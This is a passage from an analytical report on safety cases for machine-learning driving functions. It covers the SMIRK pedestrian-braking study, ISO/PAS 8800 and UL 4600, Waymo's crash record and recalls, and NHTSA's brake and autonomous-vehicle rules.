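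The evidence came from analysis of the model, simulations with recorded and artificial sounds, structured tests, and drives on test tracks and public roads. When the listed conditions could not explain a road test result, the engineers revised the list.

Burton and colleagues concluded that a convincing safety case was feasible. But they did not settle how accurate the model should be, and they published no accuracy figures, so an outsider can't tell how often it misclassifies a wet road as dry. They recommended a review by a qualified third party. Their work is good evidence that engineers can adapt the older process to a simple model, but weaker evidence that this particular model deserved ASIL B.

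### SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied an earlier version of AMLAS to a harder function. They published the software, the data and the complete safety case. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians in four steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. YOLOv5s, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights, checks the camera picture for a pedestrian.
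3. An anomaly detector rejects objects that differ too much from the training pictures, and a few rules reject impossible ones, such as flying pedestrians.
4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

SMIRK exists only in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They limited its operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the safety case consists of 34 documents, data sets and other products.

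The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers trained the model on three of them and used two more for internal tests. The last three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, appeared only in the final verification, which engineers from another company carried out. The results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
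| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this problem but also rejected real people. Within 80 metres, false detections fell from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972, about nine new misses for every false detection removed. That ratio would be different on a real road, because about 97 per cent of the test pictures showed a pedestrian. Some of the detections counted as false were real people whose position the model had marked too inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right.

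The written requirement in the last row is that 99 per cent of runs have no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to have more. The limit in the test report, however, is 3 per cent. The complete system's result was 2.3 per cent, so it passed the test but did not meet the written requirement, although Borg and colleagues report that it did.

Their results by subgroup show whom the system missed. These are shares of the pictures that contained a pedestrian, at all distances:

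| Pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Man | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone at the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Nearly all the misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. The result for men is more troubling because the anomaly detector raised the number of missed pictures from 54 to 2,600, mostly at close range.

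The only man in the final verification was the road worker, and the training figures included no road workers, so the anomaly detector may have reacted to his clothes rather than his sex. With one figure in each group, the test cannot separate the two effects, so it does not show that SMIRK is worse at detecting men. The result does matter for road workers, who spend their day where cars drive. SMIRK never brakes for an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, even if the rejection was a mistake.

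In tests of the complete system, the car started to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the road worker. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. It also correctly ignored cones, cubes and other shapes in 13 further scenarios.

A scenario counted as passed if the car met the requirement to start braking, so the two collisions were passes too. In one of them, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed, from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s, when it hit her. If it had braked immediately at 8 m/s², it would have slowed to about 3 m/s before the impact.

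Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations and intended every pair of conditions to appear at least once. But six human figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them, so 25 scenarios could not cover them all. A pedestrian came straight towards the car in only one scenario, which was the one that ended in the collision at almost full speed.

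The developers published enough detail for outsiders to find such problems, and they stated many limits themselves. The simulated background hardly varied, so the model had few chances to mistake something else for a person. The simulated radar signals were simplistic. The anomaly detector was unreliable within 10 metres, so they switched it off there. SMIRK does not cover people who are sitting or lying on the road, and the simulator had no girls or female road workers. Borg and colleagues did not analyse how the safety case would change for a real car.

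### How much of the brake argument survived

| | ABS | Road-noise model | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Wheel speeds | Sound at the wheels | Camera pictures and radar |
| How engineers define the right answer | By the physics of slip | By whether anything lies between tyre and road | By labelled examples of people |
| Response when in doubt | Ordinary brakes | "Not dry" | No automatic braking |
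| Can people read the logic? | Yes | Largely | No |
| Can engineers infer results between test conditions? | Usually | Usually | Rarely |

The closer a function is to ABS, the more of the traditional safety argument still applies. The road-noise team could inspect the model, leave out many intermediate tests and choose a cautious answer. The SMIRK team had to rely much more on the amount and variety of its data. Two projects cannot prove a general rule, and only one of them published its results, but the difference fits the predictions in the audits of ISO 26262.

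The number of kinds of dangerous error mattered as much as the choice of model. The road-noise model has one, a false report of a dry road, so its developers can reduce the risk by making "not dry" more likely. SMIRK has two, because it can miss a pedestrian or brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end crash. Any threshold that reduces one of these errors tends to increase the other, as the anomaly detector did. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. A safety case for a driverless car with the same pedestrian detector could not rely on that fallback.

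### What the new standards add

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives developers more guidance than either team had. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It also covers learned components that ISO 21448 does not, such as a learned engine controller, because ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on sensing the surroundings.

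The document covers much of what the two projects had to work out for themselves:

- deriving requirements for a learned component from the safety requirements of the vehicle
- analysing, checking and maintaining the data sets
- tracing wrong outputs to their causes
- building the safety argument from numerical targets and other evidence
- monitoring the component in use, and approving it again after retraining
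- deciding how far to trust the software tools used for training

An annex deals with identifying software units in systems built on neural networks, a question the 2017 audit of ISO 26262 had raised about end-to-end models.

Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. The standard has a wider scope and requires a safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance, its supply chain, the people around it and the safety culture of the company that makes it. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes help the developer and the assessor notice what the case leaves out. The developer must also arrange an independent assessment and keep the case up to date while the product is in use.

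Neither document sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. ISO explains that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. UL 4600 likewise leaves the developer to set and defend the limits. ISO 26262, by contrast, sets numerical limits for random hardware failures.

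The lack of numerical accuracy requirements affected both projects. Burton and colleagues could not say what accuracy ASIL B required. Borg and colleagues took their 93 per cent target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. That shows the target was feasible, but a safety target should be based on the harm that the remaining misses would cause. To set one, a developer would have to estimate how often pedestrians step into the car's path, how long a miss must last to cause a crash, and how often the driver would prevent it.

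ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change. It is a publicly available specification, a faster and less formal kind of ISO document, and ISO must convert it to another kind or withdraw it within six years. ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026. The catalogue entry names two preliminary projects to replace it, 8800-1 and 8800-2, both marked as abandoned. The numbering suggests a plan to split the document in two, but the entry does not include a new plan.

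Researchers have begun to apply the current edition. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, for instance, uses it to build a framework for collecting, labelling and maintaining driving data. To find out whether the guidance makes cars safer, someone would have to compare the faults that teams find with and without it.

### A case written to persuade

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that a team asked to show that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

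The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, largely because everybody involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

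SMIRK shows a milder form of the problem, in which an honest team can overlook a discrepancy that favours its conclusion. Its developers had no product to sell and published their weak results, but their safety case still reported a requirement as met when the written limit was stricter.

Independent review is the usual remedy. SMIRK's developers had the requirements and the data specification formally inspected, and people who had not built the model tested it, but the discrepancy remained. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had not checked the work properly. Review works best if the reviewers have enough time, can see the raw results, and lose nothing by rejecting the case.

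A second remedy is to write doubts into the argument as defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For the claim "the anomaly detector makes SMIRK safer", one defeater is "it may reject real pedestrians". The developer must then answer that doubt with evidence or leave it visibly open. In this case the subgroup results confirm the doubt, so the claim needs changing. GSN has a related device, the assurance claim point, which marks where the author must justify confidence in a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. ISO included examples in the draft of ISO/PAS 8800. Using defeaters depends on someone thinking of the right doubt, so it helps if people outside the team propose some.

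The third remedy is to keep testing the claims after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds. Suppose a developer claims that its detector loses sight of a pedestrian for more than 1.5 seconds less than once per million kilometres. If the cars record two such events in their first 100,000 kilometres, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a detector at the claimed limit would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more events in that distance. The developer can then act before anybody is hurt.

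Monitoring can also reveal a hazard that the original analysis left out. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. Monitoring in use showed that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reopen the hazard analysis because it did not include that failure.

To count a pedestrian detector's misses, the developer needs a second source, such as a lidar, a human reviewer, or later pictures in which the same person is easier to see. If that source tends to miss the same people, the indicator will stay within its limit even though the claim is false.

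## Does the road record of driverless cars amount to proof in use?

Monitoring after release also produces a field record, which a manufacturer can use to support ISO 26262's proven-in-use argument. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 270 million miles, so they are the obvious test of whether the argument works for machine-learning driving software.

### Four conditions and a number of hours

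ISO 26262 is aimed mainly at new products. As Schlummer (2012), in *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie*, explains, the standard offers proof in use for components that car makers have already fitted for years. The argument rests on four conditions:

- The component is the same as before, or the manufacturer has analysed every change.
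- The new use resembles the old one.
- The units have run for enough hours.
- The manufacturer reliably hears about failures.

The number of hours needed comes from the rule of three, but ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent confidence, so the 3 becomes 1.2. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* shows that a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour takes 12 million hours. At the 95 per cent confidence used in the parent standard, IEC 61508, it would take 30 million. One failure during the period raises the total at 70 per cent confidence to 24 million.

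Suppose a million cars have the same brake unit and each runs for 300 hours a year. Together they would accumulate 300 million hours a year. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each run for 4,000 hours a year would accumulate 12 million.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | A million cars | 3,000 robotaxis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁻⁷ an hour (ASIL A) | 12 million | 15 days | 1 year |
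| 10⁻⁸ an hour (ASIL B and C) | 120 million | 5 months | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour (ASIL D) | 1.2 billion | 4 years | 100 years |

The brake maker can therefore reach the strictest target within the production life of one model if the unit stays the same and nothing goes wrong, while the robotaxi company would have to keep its software unchanged for a century.

Operating hours are also a poor measure of software reliability. Analog Devices points out that software failures depend more on the inputs a program receives than on how long it runs, and that minor failures often go unreported. Some engineers hold that after any systematic failure, the maker should fix the cause and restart the count from zero.

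### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo counts only miles with no human driver in the car. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million such miles, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires operators to file, and the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, and because crash rates vary within a city, it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

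| Outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The last row could still change, because Waymo leaves out a crash until it obtains the police report, but even nine serious crashes would be far fewer than 58.

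The comparison counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A Waymo that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those two cars. Comparing it with a rate of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make it look twice as dangerous.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag figures also show an 82 per cent reduction, without any such correction, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

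The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. These are crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

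Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and these totals do not show how often its car hit the vehicle ahead rather than being hit from behind. Any crashes caused by needless braking should appear in this category. Even with those included, Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is about half the human rate.

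Nobody can yet use this record to compare the death rate of driverless cars with that of human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, the distance RAND's test requires, and human drivers would produce about three deaths over that distance at the national rate RAND used. But the test also requires that there be no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the test counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

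### Checks and objections

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the method and results from 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, they found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians. The reviewers assessed the method and these earlier results, not the 2026 totals. Waymo publishes the data behind those totals, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

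Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

The human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars, so it may be too low a standard for comparison. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on the streets as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. In the Swiss Re study, Waymo's cars had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims even when compared only with newer vehicles, from model years 2018 to 2021.

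Crash rates are harder to use for comparing the cars with careful drivers, so Waymo models how an attentive human would have responded in individual events. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that the model predicts an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the model starts when the danger appears, it does not show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school at that time of day. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the car should behave there.

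Waymo's cars also drive empty part of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can explain only a little, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The effect of time of day is less certain. Crashes are more common late at night, but the traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hours when its cars drive. The resulting error could make Waymo look safer or less safe than it is.

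Another limit analysts have raised is that Waymo drives on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). This does not make the comparison on those roads unfair, but the result may not hold elsewhere, for example in places with more snow than the five areas, which get hardly any.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Waymo's. Tesla's published safety statistics mostly describe driver assistance under human supervision. A driver who takes over in time prevents a crash the software would have caused, so the statistics measure the person and the software together. To allow a comparison with Waymo, Tesla would have to publish how many miles its cars drive without a supervising human and how many crashes they have on those miles, broken down by place and crash severity.

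### Three failures outside the crash figures

A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash count. Waymo's cars began doing this in September 2025, and the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

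Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its cars received 12 citations for the fault before the company finished installing a repair on 17 November, and it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The violations continued. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 cases, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four since the repair. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Any of those nine that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

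One later case had a different cause, which the repair had not addressed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A safety analysis of the learned component alone would have missed this cause.

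In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The regulator found that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

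The repair clearly did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period since has been much longer. If there had been 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 60 in the 30 weeks after it, for instance, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 2.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars behave better around school buses than people do. He may be right, since Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. To compare them properly, we would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands a week across the country.

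The second failure happened on freeways, which the crash comparison leaves out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. They had failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

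The April measures had therefore dealt with closures that Waymo knew about in advance, but had not addressed the car's ability to recognise one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with software that recognises construction zones better and slows down when it may be in one. The problem affected seven cars on a single day, which also shows that a common cause can affect several cars in a fleet at once.

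A month before, Waymo had recalled its software for another fault. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA recorded the interim remedy as tighter weather limits and new maps, with a final remedy still in development. In effect, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on the software.

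The third failure is interference at emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448. The letter named no company and gave no rates, so it cannot show how common the problem is or which developers' cars are worst.

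If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, no crash database will link the death to the delay. A developer needs to track this kind of harm separately, for example by counting the emergency scenes its cars encountered and the minutes they blocked someone's way.

### When an update replaces the driver

When a supplier in the American ABS study changed its defective valve part, engineers could retest what the valve affected and keep the rest of the brake's record.

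The school-bus fault shows why this is harder for driving software. The feature that caused the car to move had been present for some time and had not changed, but the predictions it received had. An engineer who reviewed only that feature would have found no change to test. Waymo does not say whether the new predictions came from retraining, new code or both, so the case is evidence about updates to a complex system and not about retraining alone.

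Laboratory work shows the same effect in single models. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) studied "negative flips", the cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. Suppose an old detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and a new one misses 150. The new detector may find 50 of the people the old one missed and miss no one the old one found, or it may find 150 of them and miss 100 people the old one found. Its miss rate is 1.5% either way. Yan and colleagues proposed training methods that reduce the number of negative flips but do not eliminate them.

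Each release also has little time to build a record of its own. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The faulty software was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles at that rate. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is roughly a million hours, a twelfth of what ISO 26262 requires for even the least strict ASIL. This estimate generously assumes that one release ran unchanged for all eight weeks.

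Sixteen million miles would include about 60 injury crashes at the human rate and about 11 at Waymo's usual rate, so the company would soon notice if a new release were as dangerous as human drivers. Smaller increases take longer to detect. Waymo would need about 13 million miles, or six to seven weeks of driving at that pace, to detect a doubling of its injury-crash rate with the usual statistical margins. By then the next release may be ready. A fault that appears only beside school buses would not show up in the injury-crash rate.

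Waymo pools the crashes from all its releases, and explains that dividing them by release would leave too few in each group. Studies of automatic emergency braking also pool crashes, even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating a technology's overall effect, but a proven-in-use argument needs evidence about the version the maker wants to keep using.

Developers have several ways to carry old evidence over to a new release:

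- They can replay recorded drives through both versions and examine every case in which the outputs differ. This is the closest equivalent of a change analysis for a brake, but it covers only recorded situations, and each of those only up to the moment when the new version would have driven differently.
- They can install the release on a few cars first. Waymo spread its school-bus repair over 12 days. A staged release limits the damage from a common fault, but a few cars over a few days will meet few rare situations.
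- They can discount the old miles. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, 99 per cent confidence that the new version is no more dangerous left 19 million miles to drive, which would have taken Waymo nine or ten weeks in late 2025. The 170 million miles needed at 80 per cent would have taken more than a year and a half. The 99 per cent has to come from tests of the new release.

Waymo relies on a fourth argument. It approves each release under its own safety framework and regards the good crash record as confirmation that this process works. The record then supports the company's way of making releases, much as a factory's record supports the next batch of brake valves. But the sample for this argument is the number of releases, not miles. If 30 releases in a row turned out well, the rule of three would still allow for a rate of one bad release in ten. The school-bus release passed the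 same process, although it caused no known collision.

Software updates have one clear advantage over brake recalls. They can repair a whole fleet without workshop visits, which limits how long a known fault can do harm. Waymo repaired its whole fleet this way 56 days after the first known school-bus case. This supports fast detection and repair, but it doesn't make the next version proven in use.

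### What the mileage supports

The record is strong evidence that successive releases of Waymo's software had injury crashes at about a fifth of the human rate on surface streets in five American areas up to June 2026. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and the benchmark's known weaknesses could reverse it only if they were much larger than they appear. Few new safety technologies have had so much evidence about their effect on injuries.

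The road record does not meet the conditions for proof in use. The software keeps changing, and the school-bus violations show that a change can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not reveal. The conditions of use are changing too. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, where it snows, and that it had started supervised driving with its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The recalls concerned the fifth-generation system. Crashes are well reported, but reporting of other failures is much less complete, and many of the school-bus violations came to light because the buses carried cameras.

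A larger fleet would solve only the shortage of hours. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. If each drove 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would drive 12 million hours in about eight weeks. A single software release could then reach the ASIL A figure before the next one replaced it, but a faulty release would also be running in 20,000 cars.

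## What do regulators require of driving software, compared with brakes?

American regulators have a standard for how well a car's brakes must stop it, but no equivalent for the software that drives a car without a human. The brake standard sets a test and a pass mark, and anyone with a suitable track and instruments can repeat the test. Regulators elsewhere rely heavily on audits for automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task within set conditions. An assessor examines how the manufacturer develops its system and whether its safety case is convincing.

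Countries also differ in who checks vehicles and when. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them or investigate defects afterwards. In Europe, an approval authority has to sign off on a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

### A stop from 100 km/h

eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* is the American standard for the brakes of cars and other light vehicles. In its main test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. The standard specifies the grip of the surface, the temperature of the brakes and the force on the pedal, and limits the slope and the wind. The car must stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and above 15 km/h no wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second.

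For a car that cannot reach 100 km/h, the limit in metres is

S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

where V is the speed in km/h. The first term equals the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds at full speed, which allows time for the brakes to take hold. The second corresponds to steady braking at about 6.4 m/s². At 100 km/h the two terms come to 10 and 60 metres.

In the brake test, the driver makes six stops, and the car passes if at least one is short enough. This is reasonable for brakes, because one short stop shows that the brakes can do it, and a long one may be the driver's fault. The same rule would be bad for a pedestrian detector, because a detector that missed the test dummy half the time, independently on each approach, would still have a 98 per cent chance of detecting it at least once in six approaches.

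The standard defines ABS much as the truck rule of 1995 does, but its section on ABS performance contains only the word "Reserved". It regulates ABS by testing the behaviour of the whole car. The tests include stops with a failed ABS, so they also cover the fallback to ordinary brakes.

### Stopping when told to

Standard 135 requires a foot-operated brake, which serves no purpose in a car that nobody will drive. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop this requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that systems on board would have to operate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely on commands from outside the car. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

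The proposal does change where the measurement of stopping distance starts. Today it starts when force reaches the brake control. In a car without a pedal, it would start when the driving software sends the electronic brake command, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent for judging brakes.

The brake test does not include the time it takes to decide to brake. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. If its software recognises a hazard one second late, the car needs 98 metres to stop instead of 70, but its result in the brake test is still 70. The Uber car in Tempe could have passed this test even though its software braked too late.

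According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledges that the amendment does not cover whether a car brakes when the situation calls for it. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA describes the change as ensuring that cars can physically stop "when commanded" and says it is separately developing requirements for real driving scenarios.

Testing the brakes on their own is still useful. Once the software commands the car to brake, stopping is the same physical task as before, and engineers can specify and measure it in the same way. But a developer cannot use the result as evidence that the software drives safely.

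Standard 135 limits how hard the driver may press the pedal in the test. In a car without a pedal, the input to the brake control would instead follow the manufacturer's specification. The brake warning lamp would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers may need it to decide whether to keep using the car.

NHTSA takes no position for now on how a passenger should be able to stop the car. It plans to address this through its powers over defects and later through performance standards. Keeping a brake pedal would also create risks, because a passenger could press it by accident and interfere with the driving system. Truck News' *NHTSA proposes removing brake pedal from automated vehicles* reports that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents developers, welcomed the proposal.

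The comment period was due to end on 27 July, but NHTSA extended it by 30 days. The standard in force on 10 August still required a foot control. Until a final rule changes that, a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell a car without a brake pedal or use it commercially. According to Thubron's *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*, exemptions are usually limited to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year.

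### Permission that can change

On the day it proposed the brake amendment, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a plan that would have brought it closer to auditing driving software. It had proposed the plan in January 2025, though the summary on Mondaq says January 2026. Under the plan, companies could have volunteered to report and publish safety information in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. An independent assessor was an essential part of the programme.

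NHTSA concluded that few companies would take part in the voluntary programme. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, had told it that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition also objected to the reporting and to new limits on operations. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory, because it opposed unproven technology on public roads with unpredictable conditions. A voluntary programme was unlikely to satisfy both sides, because companies could avoid its burdens by staying out, and the public would then learn nothing new about them.

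A month later NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose car has no steering wheel or pedals. The law firm Hunton calls it the first commercial exemption for robotaxis. The exemption covers certain requirements in eight standards, including those for brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Zoox still needs permission from individual states, and California requires several permits.

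The exemption is structured unusually. NHTSA seldom attached conditions to past exemptions, and those it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that this approach does not suit driving software because a service may start in a small area at low speed and later expand to very different conditions, and safety problems may appear along the way.

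NHTSA therefore divides the permission into two parts. The exemption itself permanently requires that the vehicles remain under oversight. A separate document, the operational authorisation, sets out what they may currently do. The manufacturer can start work under the first authorisation and later ask for a wider one, and NHTSA can change the terms if a safety issue arises.

The exemption resembles a licence more than a brake standard. NHTSA can respond to new evidence without starting the whole exemption again, which is useful when the operational design domain keeps growing. But the terms depend on NHTSA's judgement of one company, so another company cannot assume that meeting them would be enough for approval. The notice also describes changes in operations but gives no procedure for checking each software release, even though a new release can alter how a car drives when its permitted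 area and speed stay the same.

Most driverless cars on American roads do not need such an exemption because they are ordinary models with a steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA supervises their software mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Between June and December 2025, under its revised reporting order, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Contacting companies about reported crashes helped lead to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. NHTSA's powers apply to any dangerous behaviour, including behaviour nobody thought to test, but it usually uses them after something has gone wrong.

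### Writing a test for driving

NHTSA began work on performance requirements for driving software in March 2026. By law, a federal vehicle standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. A manufacturer must also be able to use the test procedure to make sure its vehicle complies. The 1975 truck brake standard failed in court partly because it was not practicable when it took effect.

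An objective driving test could focus on behavioural competencies, such as merging, giving way to an ambulance or stopping for a school bus. Testers can stage each task and define a successful result. NHTSA calls its project "National Competency Standards" and says the standards will be the first in the world to meet the law's strict requirement for objectivity.

The standards are unlikely to arrive soon. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced a consortium called ASCEND with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering society, to gather data for them. According to Hunton, the consortium has $5 million and will run for three years. NHTSA is also preparing its first technical guidance for developers since 2017, on subjects such as emergency responders, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. Guidance can come sooner than standards, but companies do not have to follow it.

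The United States already has a standard for a system that must decide whether to brake. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets performance requirements for systems that act when the driver brakes too little or not at all, with track tests that use stand-ins for other vehicles and pedestrians. The standard shows that a regulator can write an objective test for a decision as well as for a mechanical response. But emergency braking is a narrow task, and the driver remains responsible for the rest of the driving.

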